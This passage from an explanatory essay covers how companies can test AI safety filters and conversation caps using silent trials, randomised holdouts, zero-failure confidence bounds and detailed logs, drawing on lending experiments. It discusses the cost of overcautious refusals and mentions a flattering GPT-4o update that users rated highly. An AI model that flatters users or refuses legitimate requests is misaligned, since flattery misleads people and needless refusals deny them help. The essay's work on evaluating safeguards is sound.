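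*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) recommends that lenders cap how often they make exceptions and still hold every applicant to a minimum standard. Such exceptions can do little harm on average. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, randomising 8% of decisions lowered the system's score by about 0.5%. In a chatbot, though, a small average harm could mean a few serious injuries.

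A company can run a new filter on live traffic without letting it block anything. AWS offers this as a "detect mode", described in *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. If the old filter stays on and the new one checks only what the old one has passed, nobody loses any protection.

Anthropic ran a new jailbreak filter this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. The flag rate measures how often the filter would interrupt users, but not how many of those interruptions would be justified.

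Someone has to read the flagged cases to find that out. In *Owner-Harm* (2026), a new filter for AI agents ran beside an existing one for 30,204 calls. The new filter flagged 157 cases that the old one had passed as benign, and wrongly flagged four others. Its developer confirmed the 157 by reading a sample of them while already knowing the verdicts, so the result needs an independent check. Those 161 cases account for nearly all the disagreements between the filters, so the trial contained almost no cases that the old filter blocked and the new one would have allowed. It therefore could not show whether a looser filter would be safe.

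Silent trials are good at catching obvious mistakes. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes one in which, on the first day, a rule against repetitive text flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. The developers fixed the rule before it could block anything.

Filters also need checking after launch. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that if a safety classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, there is no error signal until someone supplies the true labels. Reviewers can supply them by routinely checking a random sample of blocked and released replies. In the third section's example, where 35% of blocked drafts were harmless, they could estimate that share to within about 4 percentage points by reading 500 blocked drafts.

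A targeted sample can be a more efficient way to learn about the worst failures. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) studies the average loss among the worst cases. Missing labels can leave this average uncertain no matter how much data a company has. The method reviews hidden cases in order of how much each review reduces that uncertainty per unit of cost. The reduction depends on how uncertain the label is and how much it would change the loss above a chosen cutoff.

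To apply this rule to blocked drafts, suppose severity runs from 0 to 1 and the cutoff is 0.2. If a medical draft would have a severity of 0.9 if harmful, and its chance of being harmful could be anywhere from one third to two thirds, reviewing it is worth 1/3 × 0.7 = 0.23. Reviewing a possible insult with a severity of 0.1 is worth nothing, however uncertain its label, because its severity is below the cutoff.

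Mansouri tested the rule on loans by hiding known repayment outcomes and then revealing some of them. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty when the rule chose which to reveal, compared with 16% when they were chosen at random. The method requires a stated limit on how much hidden cases can differ from visible ones, and a company that sets this limit too low will be overconfident. The company should also keep a random sample, because a targeted one over-represents the cases it was designed to find.

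Volunteers can agree to use a version without a cap or filter, knowing what they might see. If the company randomly assigns the safeguard among them, it gets a fair comparison for that group. But people who sign up to test a chatbot may try to break it, and few will be in the kind of distress a safety router is meant to detect.

A company can raise a turn cap for a small random sample of sessions, check the results and then raise it again. At the risks given in the second section, extending 1,000 sessions from 5 turns to 10 would cause about 25 failures, while extending 1,000 sessions from 15 turns to 20 would cause about 141. The company could not predict this jump from the early steps, so it should limit each new step to fewer sessions. With 100 sessions, the last step would cause about 14 failures. Microsoft raised Bing's cap in steps but changed the system along the way. If it had randomised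 each increase, it could have separated the effect of the higher cap from the effect of the system changes.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a company lets some sessions continue past the cap and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

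$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Zero failures in 30,000 cases therefore rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 10,000. A single failure would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 10,000. To rule out a rate above 1 in a million, the company would need three million cases without a failure.

The holdout's size determines how long this takes. If the company lets 1% of the sessions that reach the cap continue, it needs three million such sessions to collect 30,000 longer ones. It can reduce the danger by working in stages and stopping at the first failure. Zero failures in 300 sessions rules out a rate above 1%, and zero in 3,000 rules out a rate above 0.1%.

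A short trial can establish little. After the developers in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* fixed their rule, it ran silently for 26 days without flagging anything. By the same formula, this rules out only a filter that flags something on more than about 11% of days.

The formula can overstate the real assurance. If the grader detects only half of all failures, zero detected failures in 30,000 cases rules out only rates above 2 in 10,000. Thirty thousand replies to 1,000 people also provide less information than one reply to each of 30,000 people, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. The result also applies only to the kinds of cases that were eligible for random selection.

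### When is it acceptable to withhold a safeguard?

The lending trials kept some protections in place. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) describes a trial at a South African lender, where loan officers first sorted rejected applicants into marginal and egregious cases. A computer then picked marginal applicants at random for the officers to approve. The sample was 787 people, according to Innovations for Poverty Action. The lender did not tell them that chance had played a part in the decision.

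*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) studied a Nigerian lender that automatically approved 4% of new applicants regardless of their credit scores. The lender kept its fraud checks on and made small first loans, from about $3 to $36. A university ethics committee approved the study, and the researchers asked for informed consent to a phone survey about three months after people applied. Random approval improved subjective well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, and the researchers ruled out large short-term harm to income and spending.

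These trials support the argument that a safeguard can do harm by denying people a useful loan or answer. If nobody knows whether a turn cap does more good than harm, imposing it on everyone is also an experiment, but the company learns little from it.

The argument is weaker when the company has good reason to think a safeguard prevents serious injury. The borrowers had applied for the loans they received, whereas a person in crisis has not asked for a less careful model. Some harms also fall on people who never used the product. If a released reply helps someone plan an attack, the victims had no chance to consent.

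A reasonable policy would therefore randomise caps and cautious filters on low-stakes topics, and exclude conversations that involve children, signs of crisis or requests that could lead to serious violence. For the excluded cases, the company can grade blocked drafts or replay the messages privately. It can also randomise who receives a new safeguard, instead of removing an old one, so that nobody has less protection than before. It should still end the trial once the benefit is clear.

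### What the log has to record

An experiment is useful only if the log shows what happened in each case. Manapat recommends storing the risk score, the probability of release, the filter's original decision and the action that Stripe actually took. A chatbot log needs more fields, because a reply can change several times before the user sees it. This is what a company might record for the question about cleaning products from the first section:

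| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model, filter, router and system prompt | Model 4.2, filter 12, no reroute, prompt of 3 May | Separates one logging policy from another |
| Rule that fired, with score and threshold | Dangerous chemicals, 0.83, threshold 0.80 | Allows comparisons near the threshold |
| Probability of release | 2% | Gives the reply a weight of 50 if released |
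| Action drawn by lottery and action taken | Block, block | Reveals departures from the lottery |
| Draft before filtering | Full text | Allows reviewers to grade it |
| Text the user saw | Standard refusal | Keeps complaints about the refusal from counting against the draft |
| Reason the session ended | User left | Distinguishes leaving from a cap or an error |
| Consent status | Training and review allowed | Shows whom the data can represent |

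The company should fill in these fields for every message, including those that no rule flagged, to avoid the kind of ambiguity that missing heart rates caused in the pneumonia data.

The log should also record both the action drawn and the action taken, because the two can differ. The South African loan officers approved only 53% of the applicants the computer selected for approval. They had financial reasons to avoid risky loans, so the approved 53% were probably safer than the rest. Karlan and Zinman therefore compared everyone the computer had selected with everyone it had not, because comparing approved applicants with rejected ones would have reintroduced selection bias through the officers' choices.

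Existing tools supply part of this record. AWS's *Test your guardrail* describes a response that shows whether the filter intervened and can include the model's original output. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduces another interface, which returns numerical scores for severity and confidence. The probability of release has to come from the company's own lottery, and the company should record it when the lottery is run. The health-coaching study in the sixth section had to estimate such probabilities afterwards.

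Most of these fields contain little information about the user. The exceptions are the prompt and the unfiltered draft, which may include a confession, a medical history or working instructions for a weapon. A company can restrict who may read the text, delete it after a short time, and keep only the scores, versions and reviewers' verdicts for longer. Once the text is deleted, however, nobody can regrade old drafts for newly discovered kinds of failure.

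When users refuse to let their conversations be used for training or review, the company should respect that choice in its experiments too. It may still be able to count their sessions and blocked messages without storing the text, which would show how much of its traffic is missing from the data. Williams and colleagues caution that their deployment simulation best represents the filtered traffic they could use, and the results of an experiment limited to consenting users likewise best represent that group.

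### What randomisation cannot fix

Randomisation makes a comparison fair, but the result is only as useful as the outcome the company measures. OpenAI's A/B tests of the flattering GPT-4o update correctly showed that users liked it. If the outcome in Jin and Syrgkanis's formula is a thumbs-up, the formula identifies which model gets more thumbs-ups.

Measuring several outcomes makes this kind of error easier to notice. In South Africa, the extra loans appeared profitable in the lender's records. The researchers surveyed applicants six to twelve months after the experiment began and found that those selected were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to go hungry. They also reported more depression and stress, which the lender could not have learned from repayment records.
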